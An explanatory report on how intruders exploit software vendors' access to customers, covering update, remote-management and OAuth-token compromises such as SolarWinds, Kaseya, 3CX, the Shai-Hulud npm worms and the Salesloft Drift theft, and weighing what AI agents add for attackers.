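# AI agents and the trust between software vendors and their customers

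## How software vendors gain access to their customers' systems

A software vendor is a company that supplies a program, or a service that runs on one, to other organisations. Many vendors keep some access to their customers' systems after the sale. They send out updates that install automatically, manage machines remotely, read data in customers' cloud accounts and log in to fix faults. Customers mostly want this, because few have the staff to do it themselves. But an intruder who takes over one vendor may reach every organisation it serves. An intrusion through a trusted supplier is called a supply-chain compromise, and the organisations it reaches, including customers of the vendor's own customers, are called downstream customers.

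People have broken into companies through their software vendors for years, and some now use AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. According to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), a hacking group that the company calls Storm-0940 used agents to speed up a compromise of ConnectWise, which makes products for firms that run other companies' computers. How much an agent helps depends a good deal on what the vendor's access includes and how little of it involves a person.

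### Four kinds of access

A vendor that ships software updates can run new code on its customers' machines whenever it chooses. The vendor digitally signs each update and sends it from its central servers, and the customer's machine checks the signature before installing it. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives two reasons why this leaves customers exposed. First, products such as antivirus and IT management software need high privileges and are typically installed on every machine in a network, including the servers that control the rest. Second, these products communicate frequently with the vendor. An intruder in the vendor's systems can therefore add malicious code to an update before it is sent, or hold an update back so that a known flaw remains unfixed. Many products request broad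 privileges at installation even when they could work with fewer, and CISA observed that customers often accept the default without investigating.

Customers also rely on updates to fix the flaws that intruders have traditionally used, so refusing updates would leave them exposed. CISA's *Securing the Software Supply Chain Suppliers* (2023) points out that tampering with updates undermines trust in the patching that guards against those older attacks.

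Vendors also depend on other people's code. Their programmers use packages, which are blocks of free code that others publish and maintain, and each package may rely on further packages, called its dependencies. In 2026 someone tampered with two versions of Axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to fetch data over the web. Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to a North Korean state group and told anyone who had installed those versions to replace their passwords and keys immediately. Microsoft explained that the malware came in through a dependency the attackers had added, so a firm could be harmed by a package that nobody there had chosen.

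Remote management tools let someone control a machine from elsewhere. Their main users are managed service providers, firms that run the computers of other, often smaller, firms. A provider controls all its clients' machines from one central server. When intruders found a way into N-central, a widely used remote management tool, in the summer of 2026, each server they took over gave them access to every machine it controlled, according to The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*. The security firm Huntress suggested that some users consider switching N-central off, but warned that they would lose patching and remote access when they most needed them.

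Much business software now comes as software as a service (SaaS), which the vendor runs and customers use over the internet. An integration is a standing connection that lets one cloud service read or change data in another. A sales team may well link its chat tool to its customer database, for example. The link usually rests on an OAuth token, a digital pass that lets an application act in an account without the user's password. After someone approves the connection once, the application shows its token with each request, and it often holds a second token for renewing the first. Anyone who copies these tokens gets the same access. In August 2025, intruders used tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool that many firms had connected to Salesforce. Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, a write-up for the security company Darktrace, noted that the tokens gave the intruders lasting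 access with no further login.

Some access belongs to the vendor's support staff, whose accounts and tools let them work on a customer's machine or open its data. In December 2024, the vendor BeyondTrust told the US Treasury that someone had obtained a key protecting a cloud service used to give Treasury staff remote technical support. The Treasury told a Senate committee that the intruder used the key to override the service's security and get into some staff workstations. Customers can sometimes restrict support access. If a customer turns on Microsoft's Customer Lockbox feature, Microsoft promises that its engineers cannot open the customer's content for service work without the customer's explicit approval. If the feature is off, according to ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the engineers go through Microsoft's internal approval process and can reach the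 content without asking the customer.

### A backup service in a Microsoft 365 tenant

A firm of eighty people, for example, keeps its email, files and chat in Microsoft 365. Its separate area within that shared service is called its tenant. The firm wants a second copy of its data stored elsewhere, so it signs up with a backup vendor.

The vendor's application needs permission to access the tenant. Microsoft's guide for developers explains that an application with a delegated permission acts for a signed-in user and can open only what that user can. With an application permission, it acts as itself, with no user present. A delegated permission to read all files covers the files that one employee can open, while the application permission of the same name covers every file in the tenant. A backup has to run unattended and copy everybody's data, so it needs application permissions. Microsoft's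 *Understanding application-only access* gives backup as a typical case but warns developers that such access is "broader and more powerful" and that they should use it only where they need it.

Only an administrator can grant this access, and one administrator's approval covers the data of all eighty people. Once the administrator accepts the list of permissions on the screen, Microsoft's sign-in system, Entra ID, creates an identity for the application in the firm's tenant and attaches the permissions to it. The vendor registers its application only once, in its own tenant, and each customer's local identity refers back to that registration. In Microsoft's example, a fictional company called Adatum writes a personnel application, and two others, Contoso and Fabrikam, consent to it. Each of the two then has its own local identity for the application, with the permissions its own administrator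 granted.

The list can be long. Veeam's *Microsoft Entra Application Permissions* sets out what one real backup service requires. The main items, in plain words, are these:

| Data | What the application may do | Purpose that Veeam gives |
|---|---|---|
| Directory of users and groups | Read and change it | List users and groups; recreate a group when restoring a deleted team site |
| Mailboxes | Full access to all of them | Read and restore their contents |
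| SharePoint sites and OneDrive accounts | Full control of all sites | Read their contents |
| Teams | Read channel messages; read and change files and channel membership | Back up and restore channels |

A backup service needs most of the access it requests, because a program cannot copy a mailbox without reading it or restore one without writing to it. Even under least privilege, the rule that an application gets only the permissions its task needs, the service ends up with access to nearly everything. Some permissions, however, are needed only for set-up. For customers who choose automatic set-up, a separate Veeam application asks for permission to create applications and manage administrative roles. The customer can delete that application once the connection works, but someone has to remember to do it.

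The mailbox permission is also due to change. Microsoft began switching off the older interface behind it on 1 October 2026 and will shut it down permanently on 1 April 2027, according to Veeam. The newer interface has separate permissions for reading, changing and sending mail, which would let an administrator grant less access. A service that restores mail will still need permission to write it.

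The vendor now holds an application credential, a secret that the application uses to sign in as itself. It may be a long password or a digital certificate. According to Microsoft, the vendor's server presents the credential to Entra ID, receives an access token that lasts about an hour, and presents the credential again when the token expires. A stolen token is therefore useful only until it expires, but a thief who copies the credential can keep obtaining new tokens until the credential expires or someone revokes (cancels) it. If the credential belongs to the vendor's single registration, it may work for every customer who consented.

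The firm may well require its employees to enter a code from their phones when they log in, but this check does not cover the backup service. Although the administrator may have entered a code when approving the service, the application signs in as itself, from a server in a data centre, and has no phone to receive a code. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* lists the inability to pass this kind of check first among the differences between application identities and user accounts. Microsoft explains elsewhere that forcing the check on applications would severely disrupt them.

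A firm might instead accept the application only from the vendor's known network addresses. Microsoft sells rules that do this for applications registered in the customer's own tenant, but they do not cover third-party services or applications that many tenants share. Some vendors offer a way around this limit. Keepit's *Capabilities required to back up Microsoft 365 workloads* describes a default application that Keepit manages and, as an alternative, custom applications that the customer registers in its own tenant, optionally one for each type of data. Custom applications should let the customer use the location rules and limit what any one credential can access. However, they require more work from the customer, and the vendor still has to hold a working credential.

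According to CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault's SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025), intruders may have obtained secrets that the backup vendor Commvault was storing for its backup service, which gave them access to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. CISA advised replacing the secrets, but only a limited number of customers controlled their own, and the others depended on Commvault to replace them.

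### Inherited trust

A firm of eighty people may have no dedicated administrator and instead pay a managed service provider, which picks the backup product. ConnectWise's *Introducing delegated authentication access* (2025) describes how such a customer grants access. The provider sends an automatic email or a link, and someone at the customer with the necessary permissions approves the ConnectWise application. One improvement is that the provider no longer needs those permissions itself. But the person who approves the application is probably relying on the provider's judgement, and ConnectWise acknowledges that providers are "prime targets" through which an intruder could reach many small businesses at once.

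The customer trusts the provider to decide what is safe to connect. The provider trusts ConnectWise, and ConnectWise trusts whoever hosts its service and whoever writes the packages in it. This trust is transitive, so a failure at any link in the chain can reach the customer, who never examined most of the links. The customer also can't do much once something has gone wrong further up the chain. CISA wrote in 2021 that organisations rarely control their whole supply chain and have no authority to make every company in it act promptly.

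Security specialists call the first system or credential that an intruder controls a foothold. Pivoting means using access to one system or organisation to reach another. To pivot, an intruder normally has to find a weakness in the next system, but an intruder with a vendor's credential can use access that the customers have already set up and approved. CISA's 2021 guide used "supply chain attack" only for tampered software and classed the abuse of an existing connection separately, as a "trusted relationship" attack. Usage has since widened, and Microsoft applies the term "supply chain compromise" to the ConnectWise case, which depended on application credentials.

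Intruders who use a vendor's approved access are also hard to detect. A tampered update can carry the vendor's real signature, and a hostile command can come from the same management tool that issues commands every day. In the Drift case, Foulger writes, the tokens were genuine and the requests resembled those of ordinary integrations, so firewalls and the security software on the firms' machines had nothing unusual to detect. The pattern of activity gave the intruders away. Darktrace saw an account log in from an unfamiliar address while its user was active somewhere else, and then saw a burst of data requests. Darktrace sells this kind of detection and has an interest in recommending it, but CISA similarly advised Commvault's customers to treat departures from the regular login schedule as suspicious. Misuse of a backup service is probably harder to detect than misuse of a chat tool, because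 a backup service routinely reads all of a tenant's data.

### Agents and scripts

Intruders automated their work with scripts long before language models existed. A script repeats the same fixed steps against each target, and it fails or moves on when a target differs from what its author expected. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. If a stolen credential gives less access than expected, an agent can examine what the credential does open, revise its plan and try something else without a person watching.

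Speed alone does not distinguish an AI agent from a script. In one of the Drift cases that Foulger describes, the intruder logged in, requested bulk data and apparently tried to cover their tracks, all within one minute. Foulger does not attribute this to an AI agent, and a prepared script would be enough to explain it. Scripts could act at machine speed (within seconds or minutes, faster than people can review and respond) before AI agents could.

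Microsoft's explanation of what agents add, quoted in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), is partly that they work around the clock, including weekends and holidays, and try several ways in at once. Scripts can also run around the clock. Agents more plausibly add machine speed in the parts of an intrusion that used to need a skilled person's judgement. In 2021, CISA wrote that software supply-chain attacks typically took strong technical skill and long commitment, and that intruders who had reached many customers through a vendor would often pursue only some of them further. If agents can readily supply the skill and patience, more groups could attempt such attacks, and they could follow up on every customer, adapting to each.

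A faster attacker would weaken some defences more than others. Some take time to work, because a person has to notice an odd login, decide that it is hostile and revoke the credential while the intruder carries on. Others, such as a permission that the administrator never granted, take no time. The questions are therefore what an agent changes in an intrusion through a vendor, beyond what people with scripts could already do, and which defences do not depend on the attacker being slow.

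## Compromised software updates and remote management tools

The three best-known compromises of software vendors happened between 2020 and 2023, before AI agents could do such work, so they give a baseline for judging what agents add. In each case, the intruders could have reached far more organisations than investigators found they had exploited. Since 2025, programs that spread themselves without needing AI have also attacked the software packages that programmers share, faster than any human intruder could.

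### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a set of products for monitoring computer networks. About 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers had Orion, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported from a company filing, and US government agencies used it widely. These customers trusted SolarWinds' updates. According to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, a customer logged in to a company website, typed a password and waited for the update.

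According to SolarWinds's published account of its investigation, the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months when they tested adding code to Orion in October 2019. They then put malicious code into versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. They inserted it during the build, the automated step that turns source code into a finished program, and left the stored source code unchanged, so programmers who reviewed the source would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds could not establish how the intruders first got in, but it thought the likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing or a deceptive message to an employee. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress.

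The tampered updates let the intruders spy unnoticed for almost nine months, according to Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers*. The first public sign came when the security company FireEye announced a breach of its own systems, five days before SolarWinds disclosed anything. Unit 42, the research team at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, writes that the company's software had earlier blocked the intruders when they tried to run a further tool on one of its own Orion servers. This protected Palo Alto Networks, but the campaign continued elsewhere.

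According to GAO, CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies on 13 December 2020. Reuters reported that users had to disconnect the software. Defenders also sent the malicious code a command that made it shut itself down. Removing the intruders from networks they had already explored took longer. When the White House (2021) briefed reporters in March, some of the nine breached agencies had not finished the independent reviews meant to confirm that the intruders were gone.

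SolarWinds at first reported that up to 18,000 customers might be vulnerable, because that many had downloaded the tampered versions. It later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on a server with no internet connection, where the malicious code could not contact the intruders. SolarWinds inferred from a sample of internet look-up records that very few of the remaining customers had any contact with the server the intruders used to send instructions. The White House gave a similar total of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*).

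### Kaseya

Managed service providers rely on VSA, Kaseya's remote management tool, to install patches, run backups and fix faults on their clients' machines (*Up to 1500 businesses affected by Kaseya supply chain ransomware attack*, Security Magazine, 2021).

On 2 July 2021, at the start of a US holiday weekend, criminals linked to the REvil gang used a flaw in Kaseya's VSA to spread ransomware. According to The Record's *Kaseya*, they took over VSA servers that customers ran themselves, and through them the machines of those customers' clients. They did not tamper with an update from Kaseya. Rapid7 (2021) quotes Kaseya's statement that the attack directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers and, through them, fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses. Many of the businesses that depend on VSA are very small, and Kaseya (2021) mentioned dentists' offices and local restaurants with fewer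 than 30 employees.

Victims soon notice ransomware. People inside and outside Kaseya alerted the company at about 2 p.m. on the day of the attack, and it shut off access to the software within an hour. It switched off the servers it hosted, although it had no evidence that the attackers had compromised any customers on them, and told customers who ran their own servers to switch them off too. Restoration began on 11 July, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, so customers went without the tool for more than a week. A volunteer group, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, might have prevented the attack with a little more time. It had already reported the flaw to Kaseya and was working through the disclosure process with the company when the attack began, as Cisco Talos (2021) notes.

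A vendor can quickly switch off the servers it hosts but has to persuade customers to act on the ones they run. According to The Record, attackers in the N-central attacks of summer 2026 found a way around the first patch from N-able, the company that makes N-central, and N-able then issued emergency fixes on 2 and 6 August. Huntress found that after patches were available, 28.6% of its partners' self-hosted servers were still exposed, as were more than half of the cloud servers it could reach. N-able has not published a count of victims.

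### 3CX

3CX makes software for business phone calls. *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, reports that the company has more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users. They trusted its desktop app, but in 2023 some of them received a version that contained malicious code.

The intruders had reached 3CX through another company's software. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* describes the security firm Mandiant's findings. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a program for financial traders, on a personal computer. The download came from the website of the program's maker, Trading Technologies, and had a valid signature, but it contained malware. The intruders stole the employee's work login from that computer and used it to enter 3CX's network two days after the infection. They eventually reached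 the systems that build the company's Windows and Mac apps. Mandiant linked the intruders to North Korea with high confidence. According to CRN's *‘First’ Cyberattack Of Its Kind*, the firm had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

CRN dates the employee's download to April 2022, about 11 months before the alarm came in March 2023. Security software on customers' machines was among the first things to react. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a furious customer who could not make or receive calls because the firm's product was blocking the 3CX app. This was days before the cause became public, and the customer took the correct alarm for a fault. 3CX then hired Mandiant to investigate. The attack affected only some customers' systems. MITRE ATT&CK records that the intruders then concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency, but gives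 no total for the victims.

Trading Technologies rejected the label "supply-chain attack". It told Zero Day that it had no relationship with 3CX and had retired X_TRADER in April 2020, two years before the download (*Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*). That is a fair objection to the label, but it is hardly reassuring, because a customer who had checked all of 3CX's suppliers would not have found Trading Technologies among them.

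### The Shai-Hulud worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one system to another. Since September 2025, a family of worms called Shai-Hulud has spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Programmers trust the people who maintain the packages they install, and a package can run code as soon as someone installs it. The worm then searches the machine for passwords and keys. If any of these let it publish packages, it adds itself to the other packages their owner maintains and publishes new versions. Anyone who installs those versions may spread it further.

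The September 2025 wave infected about 180 packages, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). A second wave in November infected almost 500, and CyberScoop credits Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, with finding it. This version published what it stole in public repositories (online project folders) on GitHub, where programmers store code. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) drew on more than 30,000 of them and found critical secrets from hundreds of companies.

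The maintainers stopped most of the spread within hours. PostHog, whose packages were among the first to carry the worm, removed them about five hours after they appeared, according to ilert's summary of PostHog's post-mortem. Infected packages from Postman, another software company, were available for about six hours, according to *Root Cause Analysis*, which Chehab wrote for the company. Wiz traced more than 60% of infections to two packages, so removing those two slowed the worm sharply, but it was still creating new repositories a week later.

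Trigger.dev, which makes tools for programmers, reported that the worm stole credentials from one of its engineers on the evening of 24 November. About two hours later an intruder began copying the company's code. The intruder then kept access for 17 hours, apparently watching the engineer's activity the next morning, before starting to overwrite work. Trigger.dev thinks the intruder may have been a person acting after the worm had finished. Staff found out because a colleague happened to be looking at a chat channel when it filled with notifications. They removed the engineer's account within four minutes, but the intruder had already overwritten 199 branches (separate lines of work on the code), which took seven hours to restore.

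The worm did not get into Trigger.dev's own packages, because the engineer's machine held no publishing token and the company required a second login step for publishing. Trigger.dev's customers were still at some risk. The engineer later found that the computer's trash folder held a private key for an application that could read and change customers' code. Trigger.dev replaced the key and saw no sign that anyone had used it, but could not completely rule that out.

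In May 2026 the worms became much faster. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that on 11 May attackers took about six minutes to publish 84 infected versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes tools for building websites. They did not need to steal a publishing token because they got TanStack's automated release system to publish the packages for them. The packages therefore carried genuine proof of origin, which confirmed that TanStack's system had built them but not that they were safe. Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes (InfoQ, 2026), and TanStack then warned users and worked with npm to remove the packages.

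Servers at Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, ran the malicious code one minute after the first infected TanStack release, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company replaced every credential that it thought the worm had taken, but missed one. Two and a half days later, an intruder used that credential to copy the company's code and demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs learned of the intrusion only after the demand appeared, and refused to pay.

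The TanStack attack also led to a breach of GitHub. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* reports that after the TanStack attack, attackers hacked a developer of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor. They then released an altered version. It was available for 18 minutes, according to Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026), and in that time it infected a GitHub employee's computer. The intruders took about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026). GitHub said it had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside those repositories.

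TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* reports that a day after the altered add-on appeared, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in one hour. An ordinary program can work at that speed. Datadog Security Labs found that the November worm copies itself by reading its own code, with no outside instructions. Trent (2026) observes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that the attacker doesn't need to do anything more after the first compromise.

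A fixed program also repeats its mistakes. The November worm was meant to collect cloud credentials, but Wiz never saw it save any, probably because an error at any one step made that whole part of the program fail. In May 2026, according to Hartman, the credential-stealing code in two companies' infected packages did not work because the attackers had assembled it incorrectly. A person or an AI agent checking the results might have noticed and corrected such errors.

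More attackers can now run these worms because someone released the source code of the May version. Unit 42 points out that any competent group can repeat the attack and that investigators can't be sure who is behind a new one. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages, which together had over two billion installs a month. The following month, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that a version researchers had already documented was in four new package releases.

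### Organisations reached and organisations exploited

| Case | What customers trusted | Within the intruders' reach | Exploited, as far as anyone knows | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Updates to a network monitoring product | Up to 18,000 customers | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Almost nine months from the first tampered update |
| Kaseya, 2021 | A remote management tool | More than 35,000 customers, with 800,000 to 1 million businesses behind them | Fewer than 60 customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses | Less than a day |
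| 3CX, 2023 | A desktop phone app | More than 600,000 customers | No published total | About 11 months from the employee's download |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Shared packages | Everyone who installed one of almost 500 packages | At least 150 organisations lost data | Hours to a few days |
| TanStack wave, May 2026 | Shared packages | Everyone who installed one of about 170 packages | No published total; Grafana Labs and GitHub both lost code | About 20 minutes |

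In the SolarWinds case, the intruders exploited about six in every thousand customers who had downloaded the tampered software. At Kaseya the proportion was below two in a thousand, for both direct customers and downstream businesses. Perhaps the attackers had too few skilled people to use all their access, or perhaps they chose few targets in order to stay hidden. AI agents would make more difference if the attackers were short of people, because agents can supply labour but a thousand intrusions are still easier to notice than a hundred.

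The wish to stay hidden fits SolarWinds better than a shortage of staff does. CISA (2021) and other US agencies described the operation as intelligence gathering, which depends on secrecy. The malicious code reported which organisation it had landed in, so the intruders could choose which ones to pursue. According to Bing (2021), some of those they chose were technology firms that gave them a way to reach other victims. They had about a hundred victims in almost nine months, or about a dozen a month. A state intelligence service could probably have staffed more intrusions than that, so the pace looks like restraint. The intruders also had reason to limit the number, because one alert victim, FireEye, was enough to expose the whole operation. But nobody has published how many people worked on it, and a small team would also have started with the most valuable targets.

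Neither explanation fits Kaseya well. A ransomware gang wants its victims to notice, and the hijacked servers spread the ransomware for it. The main limit on the attack was which servers the gang could break into before customers switched them off. Labour may have mattered more in collecting the money. The gang reportedly asked for a single payment of $70 million to unlock every machine, perhaps because bargaining with 1,500 small businesses would have taken too long.

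The people behind the worms published stolen data openly and under a recognisable name, so a shortage of labour is a more plausible reason than caution for leaving stolen credentials unused. The worm infected Grafana Labs within a minute, but two and a half days passed before anyone used the missed credential. About a week after the November wave began, Wiz found that more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked. Hartman adds that the extortion operations linked to TeamPCP, the group that researchers blame for the May attacks, had been inactive for weeks while the group was collecting credentials on a huge scale. However, one of those operations had faulty encryption software, so a lack of people may not have been its only problem. Much of what the worms stole was also useless. The November files contained up to 400,000 different secrets, but Wiz could confirm only about 2.5% of them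 as genuine, and more than half of those were passes that expire quickly.

AI agents would therefore probably help attackers most after an attack like Shai-Hulud, where someone has to sort through many stolen credentials and find the ones that work. They would help less with an operation like SolarWinds, whose main constraint seems to have been the risk of discovery.

### Limits of case reports

Case reports cover only the attacks that somebody discovered. An intruder copied Trigger.dev's code for hours unnoticed, and the company detected only the vandalism that followed. If the intruder had stopped at copying, the attack might never have been discovered. Investigators also depend on surviving records. GAO found that agencies had kept data unevenly, which limited the evidence about SolarWinds. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anne Neuberger, a White House official, said the government has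 a limited view of private networks. HSToday quotes her as saying that the scale of potential access "far exceeded the number of known compromises", and some compromises may still be unknown.

Counts of exploited organisations are therefore probably too low, and counts of organisations that attackers could have reached are often too high because they are based on downloads or a vendor's whole customer list. Both errors make the gap between the two counts look wider than it was.

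Victims and vendors also choose what to disclose. Kaseya compared the about 50 customers who were breached with its total of 35,000, although the attack affected only one of its 27 products. Its chief executive called the impact "greatly overstated". SolarWinds complained that journalists had treated 18,000 downloads as 18,000 hacked customers. The government's figures support that complaint, but SolarWinds also had an interest in reporting a small number.

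Many of the most detailed accounts come from companies that sell security products. Palo Alto Networks uses its account of the 3CX attack to promote the product that blocked the app, and Wiz ends its analysis by offering its response team's help. Their figures can still be useful, and Wiz warned that others were using unverified secrets to spread alarm. But each firm sees mainly its own customers or its own data. In the Kaseya attack, The Cyber Post reports, the security firm Sophos had evidence of more than 350 downstream victims, while Huntress estimated about 1,000. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that Aikido found at least 868 packages infected with ChainDrop, more than twice the figure in Muncaster's headline.

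Victims' own accounts are often better evidence of timing. Trigger.dev and Grafana Labs published minute-by-minute timelines and admitted what they had missed. Trigger.dev also listed what it changed afterwards, including a three-day wait before it installs any newly published package. However, both companies recovered quickly and found no sign that the intruders had reached their customers' systems, and companies with worse outcomes may be less willing to publish such detail.

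## Stolen credentials for connected cloud services

A vendor whose product connects to its customers' cloud accounts holds credentials that are more valuable to an intruder than the secrets the Shai-Hulud worms collected, most of which were useless. The vendor uses its credentials every day, so most of them work, and it knows which customer each one belongs to. In 2025 intruders stole credentials of this kind from the sales software company Salesloft and may have stolen them from Commvault. They also used old credentials issued to a third vendor, Gainsight. None of these companies has reported that an AI agent took part.

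### Salesloft Drift

Drift, Salesloft's chat tool, answers visitors on companies' websites. It held OAuth tokens for the Salesforce systems where those companies keep customer records and, in some cases, for their email.

The intrusion began in Salesloft's GitHub account. Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and published the findings on its *Trust Center*, a web page for security notices. Between March and June 2025, someone used the account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated tasks. In its final summary, Mandiant dated the first activity to 22 March and added that the intruder had looked for secrets and copied some. The intruder then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft did not explain in its notices how the first break-in led to the second, but it later replaced secrets it found in its own code. In September,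 The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody yet knew how the intruder had entered the GitHub account.

Drift ran on separate infrastructure from Salesloft's main sales application, which limited the damage. Mandiant found signs of only limited reconnaissance in the main application.

The intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports Larsen as saying that a program automated the theft for each organisation.

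Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. Part of the gap exists because a few customers had set limits that blocked the stolen tokens, and part probably because some companies preferred not to announce a breach. Later reports often dropped Google's "potentially". CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach*, published that November, says the attack affected more than 700 customers.

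Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, so they did not expose the rest of any company's mail. The software company Elastic had received no warning but checked its own systems. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but one mailbox had been exposed.

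Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. That day's notice included instructions to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but no hint that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who followed the instructions would have restored the connection without knowing there was a theft to investigate. Salesforce disabled its connection with Drift on 27 August and with all other Salesloft products the next day, according to its *Security Advisories*. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some integrations still to follow.

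Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. Those customers had to revoke each key themselves in the service that issued it.

### Credentials in support records

People who report a fault often paste in logs and settings, and sometimes a working key, to help engineers find it. Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for other companies' websites, doesn't ask customers for secrets in support requests but acknowledges that some include them. It kept these requests in Salesforce, which it had connected to Drift. The intruder took the text of the requests but not the attached files. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 tokens that gave access to its own service. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity linked to them.

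Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a service in which companies store and analyse data. These were more useful to the intruder than another Drift token. A Drift token for Salesforce opens only Salesforce, which can cancel all these tokens at once. A key found in a support request may open a different service, and it still works after the Drift tokens are cancelled. Many companies issue such keys, so no single company can revoke them all.

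Stolen credentials also let an intruder pivot many times from one theft. The intruder who moved from Salesloft to Cloudflare's Salesforce records obtained 104 tokens for Cloudflare customers' accounts. Some of those customers may never have heard of Drift. The intruder also had data from many other companies, each with its own support records.

The intruder may have begun trying credentials found in the stolen data within about a day of the first known theft. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the intruder tested a token that belonged to one of Cloudflare's customers. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where it came from but suggests that the intruder may have found it in another Drift customer's data.

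There is less evidence that such attempts succeeded. Cloudflare only predicted that the intruder would use the stolen data in targeted attacks on customers of the affected companies.

### Commvault

Commvault disclosed the possible theft of its customers' Microsoft 365 secrets in stages. On 20 February 2025, Microsoft warned the company of unauthorised activity by a suspected state-backed group in the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that Commvault used. In its *Notice* (2025), published on 7 March, Commvault said that "a handful" of customers were affected and that nobody had accessed the data it protects. In late April, it updated the notice to say that these were customers it shared with Microsoft. Commvault did not disclose until 4 May, more than ten weeks after Microsoft's first warning, that the intruders might have accessed some of the application credentials.

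The assurance about backup data may well be true, but it covers only part of the risk. Commvault keeps its copies of a customer's mail separate from the live mailboxes. An intruder could use the application secrets to open the live mailboxes and read the customer's mail without touching a backup.

In its advisory of 22 May, CISA wrote that the intruders may have stolen the secrets, but it treated the resulting access as a fact. CISA also thought the activity might belong to a larger campaign against several SaaS companies, in which the intruders looked for cloud applications with default settings and high permissions. It advised customers to replace their secrets immediately and, if they could, to replace credentials at least every 30 days afterward. That schedule would stop someone from using a stolen secret for years, but it could still leave an intruder up to a month, and a program can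 copy a mailbox in far less time.

### Gainsight

Gainsight sells software that helps companies look after their existing customers. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but came from addresses Gainsight did not use. Salesforce revoked all the integration's tokens and removed the product from its marketplace. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, according to CyberScoop, and Larsen linked the activity to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that had targeted Salesforce customers before. In *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025), Gainsight's chief executive knew of only "a handful of customers" whose data the intruders had affected.

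A day after Salesforce acted, someone who claimed to be behind the attack emailed Mandiant a file of 285 Gainsight tokens. According to Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, investigators found that the tokens dated from October 2017 to August 2023. Only about 23% of them were still in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the rest. The file was therefore a copy of data from around August 2023. The intruders tested about 250 of the tokens on 22 October 2025, and from 16 to 19 November they used the ones that worked.

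These numbers are hard to reconcile. If replacing a token always cancelled the old one, only about 65 of the 285 tokens could still have worked, far fewer than Google's count of 200. Gainsight told SecurityWeek that each token gave access to a single customer, so one token could not account for several companies. Google may have counted every system the intruders could have tried, or some replaced tokens may have kept working.

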